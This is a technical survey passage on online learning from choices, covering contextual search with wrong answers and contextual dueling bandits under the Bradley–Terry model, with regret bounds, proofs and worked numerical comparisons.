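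Any learner that discards candidates can discard the correct one after a wrong choice. A wrong choice can make Dewasurendra's voting learner delete the witness at every scale, and it can make Gollapudi and colleagues' centroid method cut away the part of the region that contains $w^*$. The metric methods discard no candidates, so a wrong choice moves their estimate in the wrong direction, but later choices can correct it.

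### Counting misses or adding up errors

The strongest results on wrong answers concern contextual search, where the learner finds out only whether each guess was too high or too low. Sakaue traces the problem to a 2003 paper on pricing by Kleinberg and Leighton, in which all buyers have the same unknown valuation. Later work let the valuation depend on the product's features. Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme gave a method that works for any sequence of feature vectors. The method keeps an ellipsoid around the possible feature weights, cuts it through the centre, and encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid. The new ellipsoid restores most of the volume that was cut, so with 100 features each round reduces the volume by only half a percent. At most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ guesses miss by more than ε.

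Lobel and colleagues cut the region itself through its centroid, which removes at least 37 percent of the volume. They show that the worst-case number of misses is still of order $d^2$, because the cuts can keep narrowing the region in directions where it is already narrow. Their algorithm keeps a list of these directions and expands the region into a box along them, a step called *cylindrification*. Each cut then narrows the region in directions where it is still wide, which reduces the number of misses to order $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

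By this measure no learner can do much better. Lobel and colleagues let each weight lie anywhere in an interval of length $1/\sqrt d$ and ask about the attributes in turn, which amounts to $d$ separate binary searches. Each search needs about $\log_2(1/(\varepsilon\sqrt d))$ guesses to get within ε, so the total number of misses is at least of order

$$d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}.$$

With 100 attributes, a bisecting learner can make 600 guesses that miss by more than 0.001, and 1,600 that miss by more than one millionth. But its errors add up to at most 0.1 per attribute, or 10 in all. The small weight on each attribute reduces the number of misses only slightly, but it limits the total error per attribute to $1/\sqrt d$, which gives $\sqrt d$ over all $d$ attributes.

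Theorists took several steps to reach that total for arbitrary feature vectors. Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider (2020), in *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions*, improved an earlier bound of order $d^4$ to $d\log d$. In each round, their learner measures the width of the region of possible weights along the current feature vector. If the width is about $2^{-i}$, it pads the region with a ball of radius $2^{-i}/(8d)$ and guesses the value that splits the padded region into equal volumes. Each such round removes at least a quarter of the padded volume, so the number of rounds at that width is at most a constant times $d(i+\log d)$. Each loses at most $2^{-i}$, so the total loss over all $i$ is at most of order $d\log d$. Sakaue reports that Cosson and colleagues reached order $\sqrt d$ in 2026, with about $d^2$ operations per round.

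Some losses that depend on the size of the error have no horizon-free bound. For pricing, Liu and colleagues note that the total loss must grow like $\log\log T$ even with a single feature.

### Reweighting candidates instead of discarding them

When each answer is wrong with probability $p$ below one half, Liu and colleagues' learner keeps every candidate and gives each one a weight. After each answer, it multiplies the weights of the candidates that agree with the answer by $1-p'$ and the others by $p'$, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It guesses close to the weighted median of the candidates' predictions, with a small random shift.

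If $p'$ were equal to $p$, this would be Bayes' rule. The learner instead uses a $p'$ between $p$ and one half, so it trusts the answers less than they deserve. The proof follows $1/w$, where $w$ is the weight of the candidate nearest to $w^*$. Suppose a share $W$ of the total weight lies on the wrong side of the guess, while this candidate lies on the right side. One answer then multiplies $1/w$ on average by $1-cW$, where

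$$c=(p'-p)\left(\frac{1-p'}{p'}-\frac{p'}{1-p'}\right).$$

Under Bayes' rule, $c$ is zero and the average of $1/w$ never falls. For $p=0.1$ and $p'=0.3$, $c$ is 0.38, so $1/w$ shrinks on average whenever the median is far from the truth. Since $1/w$ starts at the number of candidates and cannot fall below 1, only a limited number of guesses can be far off. With candidates spaced finely enough for $T$ rounds, the total error is of order $d\log T/\rho^2$, where $\rho=1-2p$ is the reliability of the answers.

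To remove the $\log T$, Liu and colleagues keep separate weights for each scale of uncertainty. After some unlucky answers, nearly all the weight might sit in a thin strip that does not contain $w^*$. They rule this out, with high probability, by comparing a point $q_2$ with a point $q_1$ that lies between it and $w^*$. A right answer favours a half-space that contains $w^*$. If this half-space also contains $q_2$, it must contain $q_1$, so $q_2$ can gain weight relative to $q_1$ only through a wrong answer. Points near $w^*$ therefore keep their share of the weight over many rounds.

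The result was the first horizon-free bound for more than one dimension with flipped answers. Liu and colleagues state it only as polynomial in $d$, but the number of rounds their algorithm allows at each scale includes a term of order $d^{25}$. Sakaue gives $d^{25}$ as the order of the bound, which is $10^{25}$ with ten features. Liu and colleagues also asked for an algorithm that achieves a horizon-free polynomial bound in polynomial time.

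### What a wrong answer costs a metric method

A metric method can treat contextual search as a cutting-plane game. It uses its current estimate to guess the feature vector's value, then moves the estimate along that vector in the direction the answer indicates. The loss $r_t$ in the game is the size of the guess's error if the answer is right, and minus that size if the answer is wrong. $C$ is the total size of the errors on rounds with wrong answers, so a wrong answer to a nearly perfect guess adds almost nothing to it.

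Gupta and colleagues observe that only one step of their proof needs $r_t$ to be nonnegative. For a right answer, moving the estimate reduces the squared distance to $w^*$ by up to $2\alpha|r_t|$, and the later stretching and refunding can take back at most half of that. For a wrong answer, the move adds up to $2\alpha|r_t|$, and the stretch can add another $\alpha|r_t|$. A wrong answer can therefore do three times as much harm as a right answer with the same error does good, at the guaranteed minimum. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the errors on rounds with right answers total at most

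$$\tfrac{51}{8}\sqrt d+3C .$$

The learner doesn't need $C$ as an input. Cai and colleagues proved a similar guarantee earlier for their permanent stretches, but its error-free part is of order $d$, and their learner must be given an upper limit on $C$ in advance. Gupta and colleagues state their improvement in a remark in the conclusion rather than in a numbered theorem, but the argument is short enough to check by hand.

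A bound with $C$ in it suits a chooser who makes a few mistakes and then stops. If answers are wrong at a fixed rate $p$, then $C$ is on average a share $p$ of the total error $A$, and the bound becomes $(1-p)A\le\frac{51}{8}\sqrt d+3pA$. This can be solved for $A$ if $p$ is below 25 percent:

$$A\le\frac{51\sqrt d}{8(1-4p)} .$$

At higher rates, the possible harm from wrong answers outweighs the guaranteed good from right ones, and the inequality gives no limit at all.

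### Lighter curvature for less reliable answers

Sakaue removes the 25 percent limit by making the stretches adjustable. His learner chooses the estimate that minimises the sum of two parts. The first adds up the directions of past answers and pulls the estimate towards them. The second is a *regularizer*, a bowl-shaped penalty that keeps the estimate from swinging too far. After each answer, the learner adds to the regularizer a *curvature term*, a quadratic penalty for moving away from the new estimate along that round's direction.

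When the estimate has moved far enough along that direction, the learner revokes the term, much as Gupta and colleagues' learner revokes a stretch, by replacing the quadratic with its tangent at the current estimate. This removes the curvature but keeps the slope, so the estimate doesn't jump. The timing is less strict than in Gupta and colleagues' method, because the estimate may move nearly three times the threshold distance before the learner revokes a term.

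A number ε between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the curvature terms, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. (It has nothing to do with the tolerance ε used for counting misses.) If $A_+$ is the total error on rounds with right answers and $A_-$ the total on rounds with wrong ones, Sakaue's theorem for the unit ball gives

$$(2-\varepsilon)A_+\le(2+\varepsilon)A_-+\frac{20\lceil\sqrt d\,\rceil}{\varepsilon}.$$

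At ε = 1, a wrong answer again counts three times as much as a right one. Reducing ε to 0.2 lowers that ratio to 1.22 but makes the last term five times as large. Lighter curvature makes the learner less sensitive to wrong answers but slower to settle.

If the learner knows the reliability ρ, it can choose ε to suit. On average $A_-$ is a share $p$ of the total error, so the inequality limits the expected total to $20\lceil\sqrt d\,\rceil$ divided by $\varepsilon(2\rho-\varepsilon)$. The best choice is ε = ρ, which gives $20\lceil\sqrt d\,\rceil/\rho^2$. For 100 attributes, the two guarantees compare as follows:

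| Wrong answers | ρ | $1/\rho^2$ | Bound with Gupta and colleagues' weights | Bound with ε = ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 64 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 106 | 313 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 319 | 556 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | None | 5,000 |

The heavier weights give the smaller bound as long as answers are fairly reliable. Raising the share of wrong answers from 10 to 40 percent multiplies the adjustable learner's bound by 16. A learner that always guesses zero misses by at most 1 each time, so the bound of 5,000 is informative only after 5,000 guesses. For a reward head with 4,096 features, the bound with 40 percent wrong answers is 32,000.

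### Mixing learners when the error rate is unknown

A map service or a doctor rarely knows ρ, so Sakaue runs several copies of the learner with different values of ε and averages their estimates. Copy 0 starts in round 1 with ε = 1/8, and each later copy starts at double the previous copy's round number with half its ε, so 20 copies are running after a million rounds.

Only the averaged guess gets an answer, so there is no feedback on each copy's own guess. Each copy uses the shared answer, scaled down slightly if it favours the copy's own estimate over the average and up slightly if it favours the average. For copy 0, the answer is multiplied by 0.88 when scaled down. This scaling cancels the error from evaluating every copy using the answer to the averaged guess.

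The weights in the average come from a chain of two-way splits, first between copy 0 and all the others, then between copy 1 and the rest, and so on. A standard mixture that gives all copies equal initial weight would add a term to the regret that grows like $\log\log T$. The chain instead adds at most order $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ to the regret of the copy with setting ε, which is the same order as that copy's own guarantee.

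The mixture satisfies

$$A_+-A_-\le c\left(\sqrt d+\sqrt{\sqrt d\,A_-}\right)$$

for some constant $c$, whatever the pattern of wrong answers. When answers are wrong at a fixed rate, the left side is on average at least ρ times the total error $A$, and $A_-$ is at most $A$. Solving for $A$ gives order $\sqrt d/\rho^2$, which matches the floor for contextual search. Sakaue leaves $c$ unspecified, so the bound for the mixture has no numerical value. He does show how much it costs to limit bad luck. Lowering the chance that the total error exceeds the bound to one percent adds $8\ln(100)/\rho^2$, which is 58 at a 10 percent error rate and 921 at 40 percent.

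The mixture runs in polynomial time and so answers Liu and colleagues' question, but its average computation per round grows in proportion to $T$. When no answers are wrong, Cosson and colleagues' method has the same order of error and needs much less computation.

A fixed error rate is also a demanding assumption here. Once the learner's guesses are all close to the true value, it requires the doctor to judge a slightly wrong dose as reliably as a large overdose.

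### Choosers who fall short by a limited amount

For menus, Sakaue measures the chooser's mistakes by $D$, the total value under $w^*$ by which the chooser's picks fall short of the best options. The learner's *optimal regret*, measured against the best options, equals its *observed regret*, measured against the chooser's picks, plus $D$.

The same mixture handles this case because a bad choice can mislead the learner only by as much as it costs the chooser. Suppose the learner recommends $\hat x$ and the chooser takes $y$. Since the learner's estimate $\hat w$ ranks $\hat x$ at least as high as $y$,

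$$\langle w^*-\hat w,\ \hat x-y\rangle\;\le\;\langle w^*,\hat x-y\rangle ,$$

and the right side is at most the shortfall of $y$. The total misleading effect is therefore at most $D$. A copy with setting ε has observed regret of order $\sqrt d/\varepsilon+\varepsilon D$, and the mixture does about as well as the best setting, which gives

$$O\left(\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt D\right).$$

Take 100 attributes and a driver whose routes fall short by 0.01 on average. After 100,000 trips, $D$ is 1,000 and the bound on observed regret is about 110, leaving out the constant. The recommendations are then worse than the driver's own choices by about 0.001 per trip at most. The bound on optimal regret is of order $\sqrt d+D$, or about 1,010. (On sets of objectives other than the ball, such as weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1, the dependence on $d$ changes.)

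The bound on optimal regret must include the full $D$. Sakaue's example has one attribute, whose weight is 1 or −1, and a menu of −1, 0 and 1. A chooser who always takes 0 falls short of the best option by 1 in every round and reveals nothing about the sign of the weight. Every learner therefore has optimal regret of at least $T$ for one of the two signs.

### Flipped answers on menus of two

Sakaue proves the $\sqrt d/\rho^2$ bound only for contextual search, and his proof doesn't work for menus of two. In contextual search, every answer compares the learner's guess with the true value, and the answer is correct more often than not. On a menu of two, the answer shows only which option the chooser took. Suppose the learner already recommends the better route every time, and the driver errs on 10 percent of trips. The recommender that Gupta and colleagues build from the cutting-plane game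 updates only when the driver takes a different route, so every update would be based on a mistake. Updating after agreements too would not fix the proof, because an agreement is some evidence that the recommended route is better, but doesn't show whether the learner has over- or underestimated how much better it is.

Sakaue's other theorem does apply to such a driver, but its guarantee is weak. If the two routes differ in value by 0.1 on every trip, a 10 percent error rate makes $D$ grow by 0.01 per trip, to 10,000 after a million trips. Without the constant, the theorem then bounds observed regret by about 330 and optimal regret by about 10,000. A learner that always recommended the better route would have an observed regret of −10,000, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner ever outperforms the driver. A horizon-free bound for flipped choices on menus of two may still exist,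 but it would need a different proof.

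## Choices that are least reliable between close options

If the chooser follows the Bradley–Terry model, every learner's worst-case regret over $T$ rounds in $d$ dimensions grows at least like $\sqrt{dT}$ with a few options and like $d\sqrt T$ with exponentially many. In duels, algorithms match these lower bounds up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the chooser. The constant can be very large, and much recent work tries to confine it to terms that matter less as $T$ grows.

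Early results were weaker or needed stronger assumptions. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, report that Yue and Joachims's method has regret of order $T^{3/4}$ under convexity assumptions, and that Kumagai achieved $\sqrt T$ in 2017 under stronger assumptions. A 2018 algorithm that learns an overseer's weights on $d$ objectives from their preferences has regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. In 2020, Saha and Gopalan proved a bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for linear values, using a method that most later papers modify.

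### Fitting the weights

In round $t$ the learner picks options $x_t$ and $y_t$, whose difference is $z_t=x_t-y_t$. The driver prefers $x_t$ with probability $\sigma(\langle w^*,z_t\rangle)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Let $o_t$ be 1 if the driver prefers $x_t$ and 0 otherwise. The learner estimates $w^*$ by maximum likelihood, which means it finds the weights $\hat w$ that make the answers so far most probable. They solve

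$$\sum_{i<t}\big(o_i-\sigma(\langle\hat w,z_i\rangle)\big)\,z_i=0 .$$

For a single pair, the fit sets the predicted share of wins equal to the observed share. Suppose the driver compares route B, worth 0.60, with route F, worth 0.34, a hundred times and prefers B 56 times. The fitted gap is ln(56/44) = 0.24, close to the true gap of 0.26. But its standard error is 0.20, so even a hundred answers give only weak evidence that B is better.

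With many different pairs, the learner keeps track of its uncertainty in the matrix $V_t=\sum_{i<t}z_iz_i^\top$. The uncertainty about a difference $z$ is proportional to

$$s_t(z)=\sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1}z}.$$

If the learner has compared one pair $n$ times and every other difference is orthogonal to it, $s_t$ for that pair is $1/\sqrt n$. Saha and Gopalan begin with a warm-up of random pairs, so that $V_t$ covers every direction. They then use a result from the theory of logistic bandits: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights always lie in the *confidence ellipsoid*

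$$(w-\hat w)^\top V_t\,(w-\hat w)\le\eta^2,\qquad \eta=\frac{\kappa}{2}\sqrt{\frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{2T}{d}\Big)+\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has compared often. Within it, the estimated gap between any two options is off by at most $\eta\,s_t(z)$. The $d$ under the square root is there because the guarantee has to hold in all $d$ directions at once. The *saturation constant* κ is the largest inverse slope of the logistic curve over the gaps that can occur. It appears because answers reveal probabilities, and converting an error in probability into an error in value means dividing by the slope. (Saha and Gopalan use the letter κ for the smallest slope itself, so their bounds have $1/\kappa$ where κ stands here.)

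### From uncertainty to regret

Both options in a pair should be promising, since both add to the learner's regret, and the pair should be informative so that the learner gains something from that regret. Saha and Gopalan's algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), calls an option $x$ promising if no other option is certainly better, meaning that $\langle\hat w,x-y\rangle+\eta\,s_t(x-y)$ is positive for every other option $y$. It then picks the pair of promising options with the largest $s_t$.

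The best option $x^*$ is always promising as long as $w^*$ lies in the ellipsoid. Any promising option $x$ therefore falls short of it by at most

$$\langle w^*,x^*-x\rangle\;\le\;\langle\hat w,x^*-x\rangle+\eta\,s_t(x^*-x)\;\le\;2\eta\,s_t(x^*-x)\;\le\;2\eta\,s_t(z_t).$$

The second inequality holds because $x$ is promising, and the third holds because the learner compared the most uncertain promising pair. The average regret of the two picks is therefore at most $2\eta\,s_t(z_t)$, and it remains to bound the sum of the uncertainties.

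The *elliptical potential lemma* does this with the determinant of $V_t$. Adding $z_tz_t^\top$ to $V_t$ multiplies the determinant by exactly $1+s_t^2$, so a very uncertain comparison increases it a lot. But as in the analysis of the second-order perceptron, the determinant can't exceed about $(4T/d)^d$, because each difference has length at most 2. If the warm-up brings every eigenvalue up to at least 4, the determinant starts at $4^d$ or more, and no later $s_t$ exceeds 1. Since $s^2\le2\ln(1+s^2)$ for $s$ up to 1,

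$$\sum_t s_t^2\le2d\ln\frac Td\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t s_t\le\sqrt{2dT\ln\frac Td}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Multiplying by $2\eta$, which is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d\ln T}$, gives regret of order $\kappa\,d\sqrt T\ln T$. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the width of the ellipsoid and the other from the number of directions in which the learner can still be uncertain.

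### Ten attributes and 10,000 rounds

On the unit ball, the value gap is at most 2, the slope of the curve is at least 0.105, and κ is 9.5. The calculation below uses $d=10$, $T=10{,}000$ and a one percent chance of failure.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared uncertainties | $2d\ln(T/d)$ | 138 |
| Sum of uncertainties | $\sqrt{T\cdot138}$ | 1,175 |
| Width of the ellipsoid, η | $\frac{9.5}{2}\sqrt{5\ln 2001+\ln 100}$ | 31 |
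| Regret bound, without the warm-up | $2\cdot31\cdot1{,}175$ | 73,000 |

The bound is not yet useful at 10,000 rounds, because no learner can lose more than 2 per round, or 20,000 in total, and the guarantee falls below this maximum only after about 275,000 rounds. The lower bound for the same $d$ and $T$ is 56 with two options and 177 with 1,024. The guarantee is even weaker under Saha and Gopalan's definition, which allows the estimate to be up to a distance of 1 from $w^*$. Estimated gaps can then reach 4, which raises κ to 57.

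The warm-up also adds regret. On the unit ball, two random options from the same distribution have an average squared distance of at most 2. This is split across $d$ directions, so the average squared distance along some direction is at most $2/d$. Saha and Gopalan's formula then gives a warm-up of order $d^3$ rounds or more, so the term of order $d\sqrt T$ dominates only once $T$ exceeds roughly $d^4$.

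### Saving a factor of √d when there are few options

The ellipsoid guarantees accuracy for every conceivable pair of options, but a menu of $K$ options has only $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. For one pair fixed in advance, the error is at most of order $\kappa\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ times $s_t$, without the $\sqrt d$. Covering all the pairs on $T$ menus replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(KT/\delta)$. These bounds assume that the pairs are fixed in advance, but the learner chooses them based on earlier answers, so those answers are no longer an independent sample.

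Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, restores independence by sorting the answers into stages, each with its own estimate. Every round starts at stage 1 with the full menu, and at stage $s$ the learner does one of three things:

1. If the error limit for every remaining pair is at most $1/\sqrt T$, it compares the option with the highest estimated value with its strongest challenger. It doesn't store the answer.
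2. If the error limit for every remaining pair is at most $2^{-s}$, it drops each option whose estimated value is more than $2^{-s}$ below another's, and goes on to stage $s+1$.
3. Otherwise it compares a pair whose error limit is above $2^{-s}$ and stores the answer in stage $s$.

The decision to store an answer in stage $s$ depends on the pairs compared so far in that stage and on answers stored in earlier stages, but not on the answers in stage $s$ itself. The answers in a stage are therefore independent given the pairs.

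An option that survives to stage $s$ is at most $4\cdot2^{-s}$ worse than the best one. Each of the $n_s$ answers stored in stage $s$ had an error limit above $2^{-s}$, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of those limits by order $\eta\sqrt{dn_s\ln T}$, so the stage's regret is at most of the same order. Summing over the roughly $\log T$ stages gives a total of order $\kappa\sqrt{dT\log K}$, leaving out further logarithms.

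With 50 options and the earlier values of $d$ and $T$, the phased method's η is 9.2κ, compared with 3.3κ for the ellipsoid. The phased method improves on the ellipsoid's η only above about 130 attributes. Its proof also requires a much longer warm-up, whose length grows with the fourth power of κ. For ten attributes on the unit ball, the warm-up is at least 139 million rounds.

In simulations, Saha and Gopalan ran both algorithms for 1,500 rounds, so they can't have used a warm-up nearly that long. With 80 options, the regret of both grew with $d$, and MaxInP fell behind the phased method at higher dimensions, as the orders of the two bounds suggest. The regret of an older algorithm, which ignores the attributes and learns about each option separately, hardly changed with $d$. With ten attributes, the two new algorithms outperformed it, and adding options barely affected them.

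Saha and Krishnamurthy do not assume that options have values, so the driver can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their learner predicts the preference between each pair by online regression. It then treats each round as a game and chooses a random pair that an opponent who knew the true preferences could not beat by much. For preferences that are linear in $d$ features, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KdT}$. Without values, regret grows with the number of options $K$ as $\sqrt K$ instead of $\sqrt{\log K}$, which is a factor of 7 instead of 2 for 50 options. They measure loss in preference probabilities instead of values, so their bound is not in the same units as the others.

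### Near-certain comparisons teach little

Suppose the learner wants to know whether one route is worth 8 more than another or 10 more. A Bradley–Terry driver picks the worse route about 3 times in 10,000 if the gap is 8 and about once in 20,000 if it is 10, so nearly every answer will be the same in both cases. Telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 2 is far easier, because the driver picks the better route 50 percent of the time if the gap is 0 and 88 percent if it is 2. Measured by relative entropy, one answer gives about as much information for telling 0 from 2 as 1,100 answers give for telling 8 from 10.

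The logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, which is called *saturation*. If values range from $-S$ to $S$, gaps can be as large as $2S$, and the largest inverse slope is $\kappa=e^{2S}+2+e^{-2S}$.

| Values between | Wrong answers at the largest gap | κ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 11.9% | 9.5 |
| −2 and 2 | 1.8% | 57 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.25% | 405 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.005% | 22,028 |

The bounds for MaxInP and several of its successors multiply $d\sqrt T$ by κ. These successors include CoLSTIM (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) and a method based on random sampling (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024). Taken literally, such a bound implies that a driver with strong preferences is thousands of times harder to learn from than one with weak preferences.

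By contrast, *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the regret of the paper's algorithm fell as the largest possible κ rose. The simulation used five attributes, and the options were corners of a cube. Multiplying the chooser's weights by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 raised the largest possible κ from about 11 to about 59 million.

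The early proofs give looser bounds than necessary because they use the smallest slope for every comparison. A learner that does well compares options that are both close to the best, so the gap between them is small and the slope is near its maximum of 1/4. Large gaps occur mostly early, before the learner has ruled out the bad options.

### Moving κ out of the leading term

Proofs using this observation first appeared for a learner that picks one option and sees a yes or no. For duels with linear values, Zhang, Li and colleagues credit Di, He and Gu with a 2025 algorithm whose regret has a leading term of order $dS^{3/2}\sqrt T$ (*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, 2026). The algorithm weights each past comparison in proportion to the slope of the curve at the estimated gap between the two options. Two 2026 algorithms, GINOP and SI-CDB, extend the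 idea to nonlinear reward models, where the eluder dimension replaces $d$, and also have clean bounds in the linear case.

GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, keeps every weight vector that explains the answers almost as well as the best fit does. Let $\omega_t(x,y)$ be the range of gaps between $x$ and $y$ that these vectors allow. The algorithm picks the pair with the highest score

$$\langle\hat w,x\rangle+\langle\hat w,y\rangle+\omega_t(x,y).$$

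Two copies of the same option have $\omega_t=0$, so the score favours comparing different options for as long as the learner is uncertain. Di and colleagues had already used a rule of this form for linear values. The score limits the regret directly. Replacing either pick by the best option $x^*$ can't raise the score of the chosen pair $(x_t,y_t)$, which gives

$$\langle\hat w,x^*-x_t\rangle+\omega_t(x^*,y_t)\le\omega_t(x_t,y_t),\qquad \langle\hat w,x^*-y_t\rangle+\omega_t(x^*,x_t)\le\omega_t(x_t,y_t).$$

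The true shortfall of $x_t$ is at most $\langle\hat w,x^*-x_t\rangle+\omega_t(x^*,x_t)$, and likewise for $y_t$. Averaging the two inequalities shows that the average regret $r_t$ of the two picks is at most $\omega_t(x_t,y_t)$.

To add up the $\omega_t$ without a factor of κ, Ben Yahmed and colleagues multiply each one by the square root of the slope at the compared pair's true gap. The weighted sum is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Since the gap between the two picks is at most $2r_t$, the slope can be far below 1/4 only in a round with high regret. Replacing the true slope by 1/4 therefore causes an error of order $\sqrt{r_t}\,\omega_t$ per round. By Cauchy–Schwarz these errors sum to at most a constant times $\sqrt{R_T\sum\omega_t^2}$, and the sum of the $\omega_t^2$ is of order $\kappa d^3$. The regret thus satisfies an inequality of the form $R_T\le a+b\sqrt{R_T}$, which implies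 $R_T\le2a+b^2$, or

$$R_T=O\big(d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3\big)\quad\text{up to logarithms.}$$

The leading term has the same order as for a learner that sees a noisy score for each option. Saha and Gopalan had shown that duels can't be easier than scores with independent Gumbel noise. The higher of two such scores wins with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so a learner that sees scores can always simulate a duel. The GINOP bound shows that, over a long enough horizon, duels needn't be much harder than scores either.

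SI-CDB, by Zhang and colleagues, picks its options one at a time. The first, $a$, is the best option under the current fit. The second is the option $b$ with the highest sum of two terms: its estimated value, and twice the most that any plausible weight vector would raise $b$ relative to $a$. The proof bounds the regret in each round by the errors in the estimated gap between $a$ and $b$. If these errors are small, both options must be nearly as good as the best one, and the slope between them is close to 1/4. Rounds with large errors can have a tiny slope, but their number grows only logarithmically with $T$. The regret is of order

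$$d\sqrt{ST}+d^2S^2\kappa^2 .$$

This argument works because the learner's regret counts both options in each comparison. If it counted only the better one, the learner could have low regret while comparing the best route with a terrible one, and it would learn almost nothing from the answers.

The comparison below gives the orders of the three bounds for ten attributes and 100 million rounds. It omits constants and logarithms, and it also omits some smaller powers of $S$ from the first two bounds.

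| $S$ | κ as a factor, $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | GINOP | SI-CDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 952,000 | 110,000 | 109,000 |
| 2 | 5.7 million | 157,000 | 1.4 million |
| 3 | 41 million | 505,000 | 148 million |
| 5 | 2.2 billion | 22 million | 1.2 trillion |

The lower-order terms aren't small for a decisive chooser. Even after 100 million rounds, $\kappa d^3$ makes up most of GINOP's bound for $S=3$, and the SI-CDB bound for $S=5$ exceeds the most any learner could lose. The term $\kappa d^3$ is smaller than the older $\kappa d\sqrt T$ only if $T$ exceeds $d^4$, which is 10,000 rounds for ten attributes but about $3\times10^{14}$ for a reward head with 4,096 features.

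GINOP has the better lower-order term in κ, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues analyse a fixed set of options. Zhang and colleagues let the set of options change every round, as it does for a map service or a language model that answers different prompts. SI-CDB must search all options and all plausible reward models together in each round. Zhang and colleagues outline a way to approximate this search with gradient steps, but their guarantee assumes the learner does the search exactly.

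### What GINOP's simulations compared

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP over 2,000 rounds with 30 options and averaged the results of 20 runs. For linear values, they used 10, 15 and 20 attributes, random options of length 1, and $S=2$, so κ is about 57. GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and Li, Zhao and Gu's method at each of these dimensions.

They also tested GINOP on two kinds of nonlinear values. When the value was a bumpy function of one variable, GINOP clearly beat two algorithms with worse bounds and did about as well as a third that also avoids the harmful factor of κ. When the value was a cosine of a weighted sum of ten attributes, GINOP beat two algorithms that fit a neural network.

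Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute the advantage to the treatment of κ. The comparison with the third algorithm fits that explanation, but the linear experiments don't isolate the effect of that treatment. They all use the same $S$, so they can't show whether the gap between the algorithms widens as κ grows. The runs also end before GINOP's bound becomes the smaller one, which happens after $d^4$ rounds (10,000 for ten attributes and 160,000 for twenty). The advantage could also come from the settings of the other algorithms. For example, CoLSTIM ran with the values its inventors recommend, which include an initial exploration phase of 300 rounds for ten attributes and 600 for twenty.

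Di and colleagues instead tuned the confidence width of every algorithm to perform best, in simulations with 5 attributes, 32 options and 4,000 rounds. CoLSTIM and a simple algorithm with a GINOP-like score then performed only slightly better than MaxInP. Di and colleagues suggest that MaxInP lags because it selects pairs based only on uncertainty, while the others also take high value into account.

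### Noise that varies from one comparison to the next

The algorithm that did best in those simulations was Di and colleagues' own, VACDB. It works in stages like Saha and Gopalan's phased method, but estimates how noisy the answers in each stage are and narrows its error limits when they are less noisy. If the driver prefers $x_t$ to $y_t$ with probability $p_t$, the variance of the answer is $\sigma_t^2=p_t(1-p_t)$. This is 1/4 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. Leaving out logarithms and factors of κ, the regret is of order

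$$d\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_t^2}+d .$$

The bound is again $d\sqrt T$ when every answer is close to a coin toss, and it reduces to $d$ when every answer is certain, because the sum vanishes. It seems to interpolate between the Bradley–Terry chooser, whose regret grows with $T$, and the error-free chooser, whose regret need not grow.

Lower variance reduces the regret bound less than the formula suggests. For a Bradley–Terry chooser, the variance of an answer equals the slope of the logistic curve at that gap, so the least noisy comparisons also provide the least information. On the unit ball, the variance is at least 0.105, so its square root is at most 35 percent smaller than in the worst case. Scaling up the weights lowers the variance of clear comparisons but also raises κ. The full bound multiplies the first term by κ and the second by $\kappa+\kappa^2/16$. For $S=5$ and ten attributes,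 the second term alone is about 300 million.

Di and colleagues present a chooser who always prefers the better option as the extreme case, with regret of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors. But their theorem assumes that the probability of preferring one option changes smoothly with the gap between the two, and this chooser's probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero. The case illustrates what the formula would give, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

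Gupta and colleagues' bound of order $\sqrt d$ is for menus, where the learner incurs regret on one option instead of two and sees what the driver takes from the whole menu. The additive $d$ in the bound above therefore does not mean that the method is a factor of $\sqrt d$ worse than their algorithm.

Di and colleagues argue that order $d$ is optimal when answers are error-free, because recovering $w^*$ takes a comparison in every direction. But low regret doesn't require recovering $w^*$, and asking about each attribute once forces an expected loss of only $\sqrt d$ in error-free duels, as it does with menus. Neither Di and colleagues' theorem nor the menu algorithms show that a learner can keep its regret that low in error-free duels.

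## Sparse, low-rank and merely convex objectives

The number of attributes, $d$, is a crude measure of how hard an objective is to learn. If a driver ignores all but five of 1,000 attributes, or the available routes differ in only ten ways, a learner can lose much less than the general bounds for 1,000 attributes allow. But if value is not a weighted sum of the attributes, the learner can lose a lot even with ten.

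### Non-negative and sparse weights

Suppose the driver wants more of every attribute, so that no weight is negative. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so the learner can assume that they sum to 1. The set of such weight vectors is the *probability simplex*, which lies inside the unit ball. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, Sakaue (2026) extends his learner for unreliable answers so that it also works on this set. With error-free choices, its regret is of order $\ln d$, compared with $\sqrt d$ on the whole ball.

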